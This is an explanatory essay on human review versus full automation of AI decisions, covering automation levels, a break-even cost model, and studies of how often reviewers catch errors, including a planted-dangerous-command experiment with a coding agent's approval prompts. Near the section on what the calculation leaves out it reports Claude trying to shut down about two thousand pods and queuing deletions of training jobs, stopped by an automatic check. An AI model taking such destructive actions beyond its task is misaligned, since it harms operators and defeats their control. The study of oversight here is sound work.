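# Human Review of AI Decisions or Full Automation: Costs, Error Rates and the Audits That Could Justify Removing the Human

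## Degrees of human involvement in an AI decision

Human oversight of AI means having people check, correct or stop what an AI system does. The degree of human involvement varies widely. A doctor may read every diagnosis a program suggests before acting on it, a controller may watch a fleet of machines from a distance, and a company may let software reject job applicants without anyone opening their applications. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns particular people to monitor a system and intervene when they see a risk. Oversight is judged by whether it makes harm rarer and less severe.

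Human involvement in an AI decision is commonly called having "a human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the person prevents accidental harm, to the debate over autonomous weapons, where the person authorises grave actions, and to machine learning, where the person's corrections are used for further training. As of late 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out many steps of a task on their own, can edit files, operate other software and make purchases, sometimes without pausing for the user's approval. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities, and Utah has begun a pilot in which an AI system renews certain prescriptions.

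### One request under four arrangements

Prescription renewals are frequent and routine, but occasionally dangerous. For example, a patient who has used lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, for years might ask for another three months' supply. An AI system checks the patient's record, latest blood pressure and kidney tests, and other medicines, then answers "renew", "refuse" or "ask the patient to come in". In this example, a heart specialist has recently added a second drug, spironolactone. Physicians do combine the two, but the combination can raise potassium in the blood to a dangerous level, so the patient needs regular blood tests. The AI misses the new drug and answers "renew".

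If the AI only advises, its recommendation appears beside the request. The physician reads the record, makes the decision and writes the prescription. A mistake in the recommendation reaches the patient only if the physician makes the same mistake.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. For example, an AI prepares a prescription and a physician presses a button to release it. The physician may check the prescription as carefully as if writing it from scratch, or may release it after a glance at the screen. Releasing it after a glance is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

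With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. For example, a prescription renewal goes straight to the pharmacy. A physician sees it in a running list with several hundred others and can cancel it or switch the system off.

Under full automation, no person reviews an individual decision before or while it takes effect. If the decision is a prescription, the patient collects the pills, and any mistake shows up at the next blood test or in an emergency room.

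The biggest step on this path is from approving decisions to monitoring them, because decisions then take effect even if the person does nothing. A physician who neglects an approval queue leaves patients waiting for their pills, which can itself do harm, while one who neglects a monitoring list lets every error through.

Writers draw the lines between these degrees differently. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) counts anyone who takes part in a particular decision made together with an algorithm, including people whom others would place "on" the loop and people who merely rubber-stamp the result. The definition is deliberately broad because lawmakers often add a human without making sure that person can do the job. As an example of a human on the loop, *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) describes an AI that processes reports of non-serious side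 effects in clinical trials and passes the ones it cannot handle to a person. That looks more like a mixture of full automation for most reports and human decisions for the rest.

Even with agreed terms, whether a human is in the loop depends on how one defines the task. Crootof and colleagues give the example of an elevator. It is fully automatic if its task is to travel to the requested floor, since an operator no longer works the lever, but every passenger is a human in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor. Similarly, in the renewal case, a clinic could truthfully say both that no human takes part in renewals and that a physician stays in charge of the patient's blood pressure, because the patient still comes in once a year. The patient's protection depends on which decisions a person sees, when they see them, what information they have and what power they have to change them.

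### The ten levels and the four functions

The idea of grading automation in steps comes from research on undersea work. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, robots able to work alone did not exist, and many underwater jobs varied too much for a fixed program. The practical answer was to split the work between a person and a computer. An operator at the surface could move the arm directly or have the computer run a short routine, such as taking a nut off a bolt, and could take back control by pulling the stick. Work can be shared this way to many different degrees, which Sheridan and Verplank arranged on a scale of ten levels.

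Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, later gave the scale a shorter wording. For the prescription renewal it comes to this:

| Level | What the software does with the request |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the physician does all the work |
| 2 | Lists every option: renew, change the dose, switch drugs, refuse, call the patient in |
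| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the physician approves |
| 6 | Gives the physician a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the physician |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the physician only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the physician only when its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the physician |

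At levels 2 to 4 the system gives advice, and at level 5 a person approves each decision. Monitoring begins at level 6, where the system acts unless the person objects. Level 7, where the system acts and then notifies the person, is harder to classify. A physician who learns of a prescription renewal a minute after the system sends it can still phone the pharmacy to stop it. But if a pump has already injected a drug, the notice comes too late, and level 7 amounts to full automation with a record of what happened. How quickly an action becomes irreversible therefore matters as much as its level on the scale.

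Parasuraman and colleagues also saw that a single number leaves out a good deal, because a decision involves four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting on the decision. In the renewal case, gathering means fetching the patient's test results and list of medicines, and analysis means working out, for example, whether two drugs interact. Deciding means choosing whether to renew or refuse, and acting means sending the order to the pharmacy.

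Many clinics could automate gathering information and sending orders almost completely and still leave the decision to a physician. Alternatively, a nurse might type in the medicines by hand and let a program decide. These functions require different abilities and fail in different ways. Sending an order correctly requires reliable software, while judging whether a patient should stay on a drug may require facts that nobody has written down. A mistake in analysis may do no damage if someone competent makes the decision afterwards, but a mistake in the action itself reaches the patient.

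The separation also exposes a weakness in the phrase "a human in the loop", which doesn't specify the stage at which the human is involved. Suppose the physician approves each renewal but sees only a summary that the AI has compiled, and the summary omits spironolactone. The physician makes the decision, but no human takes part in gathering the information, so even a careful physician would release that prescription.

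Another difficulty with ranking automation by level is that higher levels look like progress. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. The car industry uses a scale from zero, where a person does all the driving, to five, where the vehicle can drive itself in all conditions. Crootof and colleagues point out that level five describes what the car can do, and leaves open whether a person takes the wheel. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, reached a similar view from interviews with eighteen senior practitioners in software, banking, defence and other fields. They had earlier proposed a single five-level scale, but replaced it with eight separate dimensions, including the authority an organisation gives its AI agents and the way people oversee them. A higher level on either of these is not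 in itself better, because the two need to fit each other. Eighteen interviews about software engineering cannot establish that this holds in a hospital, but the distinction between authority and oversight is easy to apply there. An AI with narrow authority may need little supervision, while a supervisor may be unable to control one with wide authority.

### What the person is there to do

Whether a human reviewer is worth keeping depends on the reviewer's role, which the rules requiring one often leave unstated. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible roles. Some have little to do with the quality of decisions, such as slowing the process down, preserving employment, or helping users deal with the machine. Four roles matter most in deciding whether the human can safely be removed.

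The most obvious reason to involve a human is to catch errors. Crootof and colleagues divide these into plain mistakes, answers that are right for most people but wrong for this one, and answers that reflect a bias in the data. The missed spironolactone is a plain mistake. As an example of the second kind, they describe a program that rates a treatment's risk on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion. That assumption is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions on religious grounds.

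A person may also be there to stop a failing system. For example, if the connection to the laboratory breaks one night, the renewal program might start reading every missing kidney test as normal. Each renewal may seem unremarkable on its own, so someone has to notice the pattern and shut the program down. The clinic then needs enough staff to handle the requests by hand. The power to bring a whole system to a safe halt is different from the power to override a single output, and *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes that the draft of the European Union's AI Act listed them separately among the things an overseer should be able to do.

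A human may also be involved to take responsibility for a decision, as a licensed physician does by signing a prescription. But the person who signs may have no real control. Crootof and colleagues describe the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which killed ten sailors. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this removed several safeguards and let crew members transfer the steering between stations without realising it. The Navy charged him with homicide, while nobody who had developed or installed the system faced any known consequences. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes the general danger as scapegoating, since such arrangements often fail for reasons outside the person's control. Kandikatla and Radeljić also warn that putting a human into the process does not settle who is accountable.

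Finally, the affected person may need someone to appeal to. A patient whose renewal the system refuses wants a reason and a chance to put the case to somebody who can change the answer. Michigan's unemployment agency showed what happens without such a person. Its MIDAS system flagged people for benefit fraud and sent automatic questionnaires, often to electronic mailboxes that nobody was reading. When no reply came, it began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit found that 93 percent of the fully automated findings were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those a human had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so the gap does not measure how many errors the reviewers caught. People whom MIDAS wrongly accused needed a human who would listen, and anyone wrongly accused by a far more accurate system would need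 one just as much.

An audit of accuracy therefore bears directly on only two of the four jobs. It can show how many errors there are for a reviewer to catch and, if repeated often enough, that a system has begun to fail. It cannot make anyone answerable for a bad prescription or give a patient someone to call. Crootof and colleagues observe that a regulator may want a human present for reasons unrelated to performance, even if performance suffers somewhat. Those reasons would still apply however low the error rate an audit found.

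The same reviewer does not have to do all four jobs. A clinic could let renewals go out unchecked, make its medical director answerable for all of them and staff a telephone line for patients who object, though the law might not accept that arrangement.

### Review and audit

A review is a person's check of one decision. An audit is a structured test of the system over many decisions, which someone uses to judge whether review is still necessary. Gaube and colleagues draw a similar distinction. In what they call real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects an error in an AI-written report about a specific patient. In systemic oversight, people study how the AI behaves across many cases, and may retrain it or change how the hospital uses it. One person can do both, as when a radiologist who corrects a report notices that the same error keeps returning and tells the people who maintain the system.

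An audit of the renewal program might take two thousand past requests and ask physicians to decide each one without seeing the AI's answer. The auditors would then compare the two sets of decisions and examine every disagreement. This would give an error rate, such as four unsafe renewals in two thousand, which helps future patients if the clinic acts on it. The audit would probably come too late for those four patients, who would already have taken their pills. Reviewing each decision before the prescription is issued can protect the current patient, but it gives an error rate only if someone collects the results.

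The two also depend on each other more than the definitions suggest. If physicians approve every renewal, the clinic's records show how well the physicians and the AI perform together, but not what the AI would have done alone, unless the clinic kept the AI's original answers. Once the physicians stop checking, their corrections stop too, so the clinic loses one way of learning that something has changed.

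A clinic that replaces physician review with audits gives up the chance to catch errors before they harm individual patients, and relies instead on evidence that such errors are rare. To justify this, it would need to know how many errors physicians catch, how many they introduce, and what else they could do with the time. It would need an audit large enough to find rare, serious mistakes, and reason to believe that next year's patients will resemble those in the test. It would also have to say who is responsible for a bad renewal and whom the patient can call.

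## What human review costs and when it pays

A review costs about the same whether the AI was right or wrong, but it saves money only when the reviewer finds an error. If the AI rarely makes mistakes, reviewers spend most of their time confirming correct decisions. Below some error rate, catching errors saves less money than the reviews cost.

### The break-even error rate

Without human review, the clinic that uses an AI system to renew prescriptions has an expected loss per decision equal to the AI's error rate, e, multiplied by the average loss from an uncaught error, L. If one decision in a hundred is wrong and an uncaught error costs $5,000 on average, the expected loss is $50 per decision.

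A perfect reviewer would remove the whole of that loss for the cost of the review, r, plus the cost of the delay, d. Review would then pay whenever e × L exceeded r + d. Real reviewers catch only a share of the errors, the catch rate c, so they save only e × c × L. They also make wrong overrides, reversing decisions that the AI got right. If they reverse a share f of the correct decisions, and each reversal costs M, this adds (1 − e) × f × M to the bill. Review therefore pays when

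e × c × L > r + d + (1 − e) × f × M

Gathering the terms that contain e on one side gives e × (c × L + f × M) > r + d + f × M. The break-even error rate, below which reviewing every decision costs more than it saves, is then

e* = (r + d + f × M) / (c × L + f × M)

Researchers have published rules very similar to this one. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives one for programs that read figures from financial documents. The rule compares the expected loss from accepting a figure with the cost of checking it plus the loss from errors the check misses. Under this rule, no single confidence threshold suits every figure, because a wrong payment total and a wrong reference number do different amounts of damage.

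*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) also penalizes the reviewer's mistakes, but describes the reviewer with a single accuracy figure. Under that assumption, a reviewer who corrected 60 percent of the AI's errors would also spoil 40 percent of its correct decisions. A reviewer who approves nearly everything catches few of the AI's errors and overturns few of its correct decisions, so it is better to measure the two rates separately.

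### A worked example

In this invented example, a physician's review of one renewal costs $8 and the delay costs $2. The physician reverses 1 percent of the AI's correct decisions, and each reversal costs $200, mostly for unnecessary visits. An uncaught error costs $5,000 on average.

Now compare two physicians. The first catches 60 percent of the AI's errors, another invented figure. The second catches 13.6 percent, a rate borrowed from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which describes an experiment with paid testers who approved or refused a coding agent's commands. The break-even error rate is about 0.4 percent with the first physician and about 1.8 percent with the second. If the AI errs in 1 percent of cases, a thousand decisions work out as follows:

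| Per 1,000 decisions | Catch rate 60% | Catch rate 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 10 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 6 | 1.4 |
| Loss avoided | $30,000 | $6,800 |
| Cost of review and delay | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of wrong overrides | $1,980 | $1,980 |
| Net result of reviewing | gain of $18,020 | loss of $5,180 |

Review saves a net $18 or so per decision in the first case and loses about $5 in the second, although the AI is the same. To replace the first physician without raising costs, the AI must err less than once in 250 decisions. Less than once in about 57 is enough to replace the second, because that physician is a weaker reviewer.

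This is a reason to either drop the second physician's review or improve it. At an error rate of 1 percent, each decision costs the clinic about $55 with the weak reviewer, $50 with no reviewer and $32 with the good one. Dropping the weak review saves $5, while raising its catch rate to 60 percent saves $23 if the better review costs no more. It probably would cost more, since careful reading takes time, but the clinic could spend up to $18 extra on each review before having no reviewer became cheaper. A company that compares only its present reviewers with full automation will miss the option of improving the review.

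The size of the loss matters just as much. If an uncaught error cost $50,000, the good reviewer would be worth the cost as long as the AI's error rate was above 0.04 percent. If it cost less than about $74, the weak reviewer would never be worth the cost, however often the AI was wrong. A break-even rate applies only to one kind of decision and one group of reviewers. It also isn't a safety standard, because at an error rate of 0.4 percent, unreviewed errors would still cost the clinic an average of $20 per decision.

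### How long a reviewer should look

The formula treats the cost of a review and the catch rate as separate numbers, but a reviewer who spends longer usually finds more. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses the mathematics of search to work out how long a sensible reviewer would look. In its model, each draft contains at most one error that matters, and finding it takes five minutes on average. The chance of having found it rises quickly at first and then more slowly, reaching about 63 percent after five minutes and 86 percent after ten. A caught error takes ten minutes to repair, and a missed one takes ten hours to undo.

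On these figures, checking costs more than it saves if fewer than about 0.85 percent of drafts contain an error. Above that rate, the reviewer should keep checking until another minute would cost more than it is likely to save. For an AI that errs in 8.5 percent of drafts, that means about eleven and a half minutes per draft. Errors then remain in 0.85 percent of drafts after review, and this rate is the same for any AI above the threshold, because the reviewer spends less time checking a better AI's work. Improving the AI therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate, until the AI is good enough for checking to stop.

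All this assumes that the reviewer knows the AI's error rate. A reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is spends less time checking and appears to save about 12 minutes a task, but loses about 33 minutes once Lijo counts the extra errors. A reviewer who is ten times too suspicious loses only about 7 minutes. These figures depend on the assumed search curve, but overtrust makes work faster and worse for any curve.

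Lijo tested this with an AI model that reviewed one-page financial briefs drafted by another model. The reviewer's instructions said that looking up a figure took three minutes and that an error it missed would lose ten hours, so looking up all nine figures saved time on average if more than 4.5 percent of briefs contained an error. When the reviewer knew the true rate and it was 2 percent, it checked nothing in three reviews out of four. At 10 percent and above, it checked every figure in every review. Lijo then told the reviewer the rate was 3 percent when it was really 30. The reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, which lost an average of 135 minutes per brief. Because the reviewer was an AI following time estimates in its instructions, the result is weak evidence of how people behave, but it shows how much time a review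 can lose when the reviewer's idea of the error rate is out of date.

### Review as a bottleneck

Review also limits how much time an AI can save. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes, 20 of them for review, and an AI does the other 80 minutes of work ten times faster, in 8 minutes. The task now takes 28 minutes with review, about 3.6 times faster than before, or 8 minutes without review, 12.5 times faster. Even if the AI did its part instantly, review would still take 20 minutes, so the task could be at most five times faster. The part of a job that nobody speeds up limits how much faster the whole job can get, which engineers call Amdahl's law, after a result about computers.

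Review can take a large share of the time. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, compared doing the work with assessing an AI's attempt on 220 assignments. Doing the work took an expert 404 minutes on average and cost $361, while assessing an AI's attempt took 109 minutes and cost $86. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced its drafts about 90 times faster than the experts. If an expert reviewed every draft, and redid the task unless the draft was better than a human's, the work as a whole went only 1.12 times faster. Allowing the AI repeated attempts raised this to 1.39.

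Newer models write better drafts, so experts would redo fewer of them. But Lijo notes that 109 minutes of review would limit GPT-5 to 3.6 times the expert's speed even if every draft were perfect. The 109 minutes comes from graders comparing work for a test, and a manager who knows the job might be quicker. Either way, once the AI's own share of the time is small, speeding up review saves more time than speeding up the AI.

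### What companies gained by reviewing less

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user before running many commands. Since August 2026, its default for individual and team subscribers has been "auto mode", in which an automated classifier allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. Any gain from this change comes from replacing human approval of commands with an automated check.

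In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. That follows almost directly from removing the prompts, and doesn't show how much useful work the agent did. The number of completed pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before adding them to a product, is more informative. Anthropic says that at business customers that adopted auto mode, people using it complete about 25 percent more of them.

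Those users may well have differed from the others before they switched. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers at one software company, found that the first to adopt AI coding tools were already nearly two standard deviations more productive than their colleagues. Anthropic's announcement mentions no adjustment for this, so some of the 25 percent may not be due to auto mode.

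At the company that He and colleagues studied, each reviewer's load doubled as AI output grew faster than the number of reviewers. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling pull requests per developer within a year. By April 2026 that rate had reached 2.09 times its earlier level, with a rise of about 1.5 times clearly tied to each developer's own use of AI. Total volume had more than tripled, while the number of reviewers had grown by half.

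The company coped mainly by reviewing less. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. The changes that still got a careful human reading took longer to complete. Before the surge, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first edit to completion. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Changes written with AI also took about 20 percent longer to get through review than comparable changes by the same developers.

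In the cost model, a crowded queue raises the cost of delay and probably lowers the catch rate, because reviewers hurry. Both effects raise the break-even error rate, so review can stop being worth its cost even though the AI hasn't improved. A company in that position could hire more reviewers instead of dropping review.

He and colleagues found no sign that lighter review did immediate damage. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and merging an AI-written change was not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. Human review may have been catching few problems, or the automated reviewers may have caught the ones people no longer did. These measures also miss slow-growing problems, such as code that becomes hard to maintain, so the result rules out little beyond a sudden collapse in quality.

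Human review is worth less when an automated reviewer has already caught some of the errors. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on bugs that people had found and confirmed in open-source projects. The best caught 71.9 percent, up from 47.7 percent for the best model five months earlier. If an automated checker caught the same share of errors in the clinic's renewals, an error rate of 1 percent would fall to about 0.28 percent, below the 0.4 percent at which review by even the good physician breaks even. The remaining errors might also be the hardest for people to find, which would further weaken the case for a second check. Yang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people should keep reviewing code, because AI reviewers still miss many bugs that humans found and do markedly worse on companies' private code. Whether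 that human review is worth the money depends on the cost of a missed bug.

Even where review delays work, removing it may not lead to much more finished work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Those who had adopted the full range of AI tools recorded 180 percent more sets of code changes, but worked on only 50 percent more projects and released only 30 percent more software. The release figure excludes agents that work unattended, because they cannot release software themselves (Eastwood, *AI boosts worker productivity*, MIT Sloan School of Management). Without those agents, code changes rose by about 140 percent, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 30 percent rise in releases.

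Review probably accounts for part of this gap. In the economic model that Demirer and colleagues use, automated output is useful only to the extent that a person reviews it. They estimate that AI output is a poor substitute for human effort at the next stage, so even unlimited code would yield a limited amount of finished software. But that effort includes design, coordination and integration as well as review, and the estimate doesn't separate them.

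The pattern of the losses also suggests that review explains only part of them. Lines of code rose to 17.3 times their earlier level but pull requests rose to only 2.5 times, so most of the loss came before formal review began, though developers also check an agent's code as they work. App stores received more new apps, but total use of new apps did not rise, even though no reviewer was stopping people from downloading them.

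The earlier bottleneck calculation changes if another slow stage follows review. Suppose testing and release take 20 of the original 100 minutes, review takes another 20, and AI speeds up only the remaining 60. The task then goes 2.2 times faster with review and 3.8 times faster without it. Removing the reviewer still helps, but much less than when review was the only slow step.

### What the calculation leaves out

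The formula adds up losses regardless of who bears them. A clinic pays for its physicians' time, while much of the harm from a bad renewal falls on the patient. If the clinic had to pay only $500 of the $5,000 loss, its break-even error rate with the good physician would be about 4 percent instead of 0.4 percent. Between those two rates, the clinic would save money by dropping review, but the added losses, mostly to patients, would exceed the savings. Making the clinic liable for the full loss would close this gap, which is one practical reason to settle responsibility before removing the reviewer.

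Responsibility can also be a reason for review. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, uses auto mode for most work but checks each action by hand when the agent touches live infrastructure. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he told Vorwerck. A physician who signs a prescription may want to read it even if the review loses $5 on average.

The formula accounts for only part of what appeals do. If a patient can quickly get a wrongful refusal reversed, the refusal does less harm, so checking it beforehand is worth less. Appeals don't help a patient who receives an unsafe renewal and sees no reason to complain. The formula also assigns no value to being heard, which people may want even when the original decision was correct.

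The most serious omission is that errors can affect many cases at once. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to shut down programs across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its software. Claude had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Auto mode stopped the commands. When a few commands can do that much damage, the average loss per decision is a poor measure of the risk. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that their own savings estimates also leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

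Many small errors can also share one cause. An error rate of 1 percent might mean ten scattered mistakes in every thousand renewals, or a system that works perfectly for 99 days and gets every decision wrong on the hundredth. The formula gives both the same expected cost, but in the second case a reviewer who catches one error can stop the system and prevent the rest, so the review is worth far more than the formula's estimate. Even the physician who catches only 13.6 percent of errors would have about a 95 percent chance of noticing at least one of the first twenty, if the chance of noticing each error were independent of the others. The chances may not be independent. If the summary on the screen omits the same drug every time, a physician who misses the first error will probably miss all twenty.

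## How often reviewers catch an AI's errors

Measured catch rates can be much lower than the 60 percent assumed for the clinic's better physician. Researchers studying industrial automation identified some of the reasons in the 1980s.

### Why monitoring is hard

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined the work left to people in automated industrial plants. Designers often saw operators as unreliable and automated as much of the job as they could. Operators were usually left to monitor the automatic controls and take over when something went wrong. Bainbridge argued that people are bad at monitoring and that automation makes them worse at taking over.

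Experiments on vigilance showed that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators write down the readings at intervals to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Good automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control.

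Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new setting with few adjustments, while one who has spent years only monitoring may overcorrect and make it swing above and below the target. Operators who ran plants by hand also came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who steps in during an emergency has no time for that, yet needs more skill than during normal operation.

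Bainbridge thought it a more serious problem that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person does, then asks a person to check those decisions. The operator can't follow the calculations as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which is a doubtful check if human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decision.

This applies only partly to a physician who approves prescription renewals. The physician has to click on each request, so they can't drift off entirely, as someone watching a control panel might. But they can click without paying attention, just as someone can write a number in a logbook without thinking about it.

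### An experiment with planted errors

An organisation can rarely tell from its ordinary records what share of an AI's errors its reviewers catch. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that rates the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the tool's recommendation in 95 percent of cases. If the tool was wrong in 5 percent of cases, the officers may have corrected every mistake, or they may have overruled it only where it was right and corrected none. Similarly, users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, but most of the commands are safe, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them.

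Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which decisions are wrong, so Anthropic planted errors. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

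The testers blocked the command 143 times, which gives the 13.6 percent catch rate of the clinic's weaker physician. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic check, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The published counts are enough to work out how far the two overlapped:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
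| Automatic check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring a tester's approval as well as the automatic check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Testers caught about 5 percent of the 116 commands that the check missed, well below their overall rate of 13.6 percent. Six catches are too few for a precise estimate, but they are consistent with the suspicion that errors that software misses are also hard for people to spot. An organisation that already uses an automatic check should therefore measure how many of the remaining errors its reviewers catch, because their overall catch rate may overstate what they add to the check.

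Testers also did worse in longer sessions, blocking about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people. If those who reached 50 prompts were quicker to click from the start, tiredness explains only part of the drop.

Even so, a drop of that size would matter a great deal to the clinic. With the costs assumed earlier, a physician who catches 17 percent of errors is worth paying if the AI errs in more than about 1.4 percent of renewals. At a catch rate of 5 percent, the threshold rises to about 4.8 percent. If the AI errs in 3 percent of renewals, review could be worth its cost at nine in the morning but not by eleven.

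The artificial setting could have lowered or raised the share of errors caught. The testers weren't working on their own code, and a developer with a year's work at stake might read more carefully. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care, and many real errors are harder to see than a plainly dangerous command. Anthropic published the study to support a change to its own product. The study doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands, so their rate of wrong overrides is unknown.

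Weaker evidence from real projects points the same way. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm, and people who preferred manual approval may have been doing different work, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the reviewer alone.

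### Prompts and plans

The same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for a task, compared with 3 percent of its individual permission requests.

These are rejection rates, which may be only weakly related to catch rates. Plans may be wrong more often than commands, and a user may reject a good plan because they prefer another approach. Still, a gap this large suggests that people who approve commands with little scrutiny do exercise judgement when they are able to assess what they are shown. A plan arrives at a natural pause, before the work begins, and describes how the agent will pursue the user's goal, which the user knows better than the AI does. A command is one of dozens or hundreds in a day, often interrupts other work, and may be impossible to assess without facts that aren't on the screen.

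Permission checks catch no errors if they irritate users enough that they turn them off. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

One remedy is to ask people fewer, larger questions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the user all the related changes at once. The clinic might similarly have a physician review a patient's full medication list twice a year instead of clicking through every renewal. A physician who sees the full list has a fair chance of noticing spironolactone next to lisinopril. But a patient who started spironolactone in March could go until the summer before anyone noticed the combination.

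Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the AI will carry it out properly. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent's plan accurately described what it would do. Someone who reviewed only plans would have missed all the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, because none would have appeared in a plan. If people review only plans, something else, possibly software, has to check the individual actions.

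### Following the AI and overruling it

Even alert reviewers can miss an AI's errors because of automation bias, especially if they see the AI's answer before forming their own. EDPS describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from an AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and experienced radiologists were also affected.

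Explaining the AI's reasoning to help reviewers catch errors can instead make their decisions worse. In another experiment that EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case histories. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation, perhaps because a plausible reason makes a wrong answer more convincing.

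Reviewers can also overrule an AI often without correcting its faults. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study led by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a sum of money to return to a lender. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

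Some participants decided alone. Others saw recommendations from one of two AIs. The "generic" AI took gender and nationality into account, favouring men strongly and Germans somewhat, while the "fair" AI ignored both. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no visible difference, as participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, little better than chance. This weak influence still changed the outcome. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality.

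Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The participants overruled the AIs partly to suit their own preferences and did not target the AIs' faults, though so many overrides would look like vigorous oversight in an organisation's records. Most participants would have earned more by following either AI every time.

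The pay may explain some of this. Participants earned money by picking strong performers, and the generic AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair one on the researchers' data (over 91 percent against less than 85), so correcting its discrimination could cost them money. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override. The experiment is better evidence of how reviewers behave when they are rewarded for a goal other than fairness than of how well they could detect discrimination if that were their job.

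In a University of Washington hiring experiment, 528 participants screened applicants for 16 kinds of job and mirrored the racial bias in simulated AI recommendations, even when the bias was moderate, according to Human Resources Director's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The two experiments differed in how readily people followed the AI, but in neither did human review reliably remove the AI's bias.

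### Whether reviewers lose their skills

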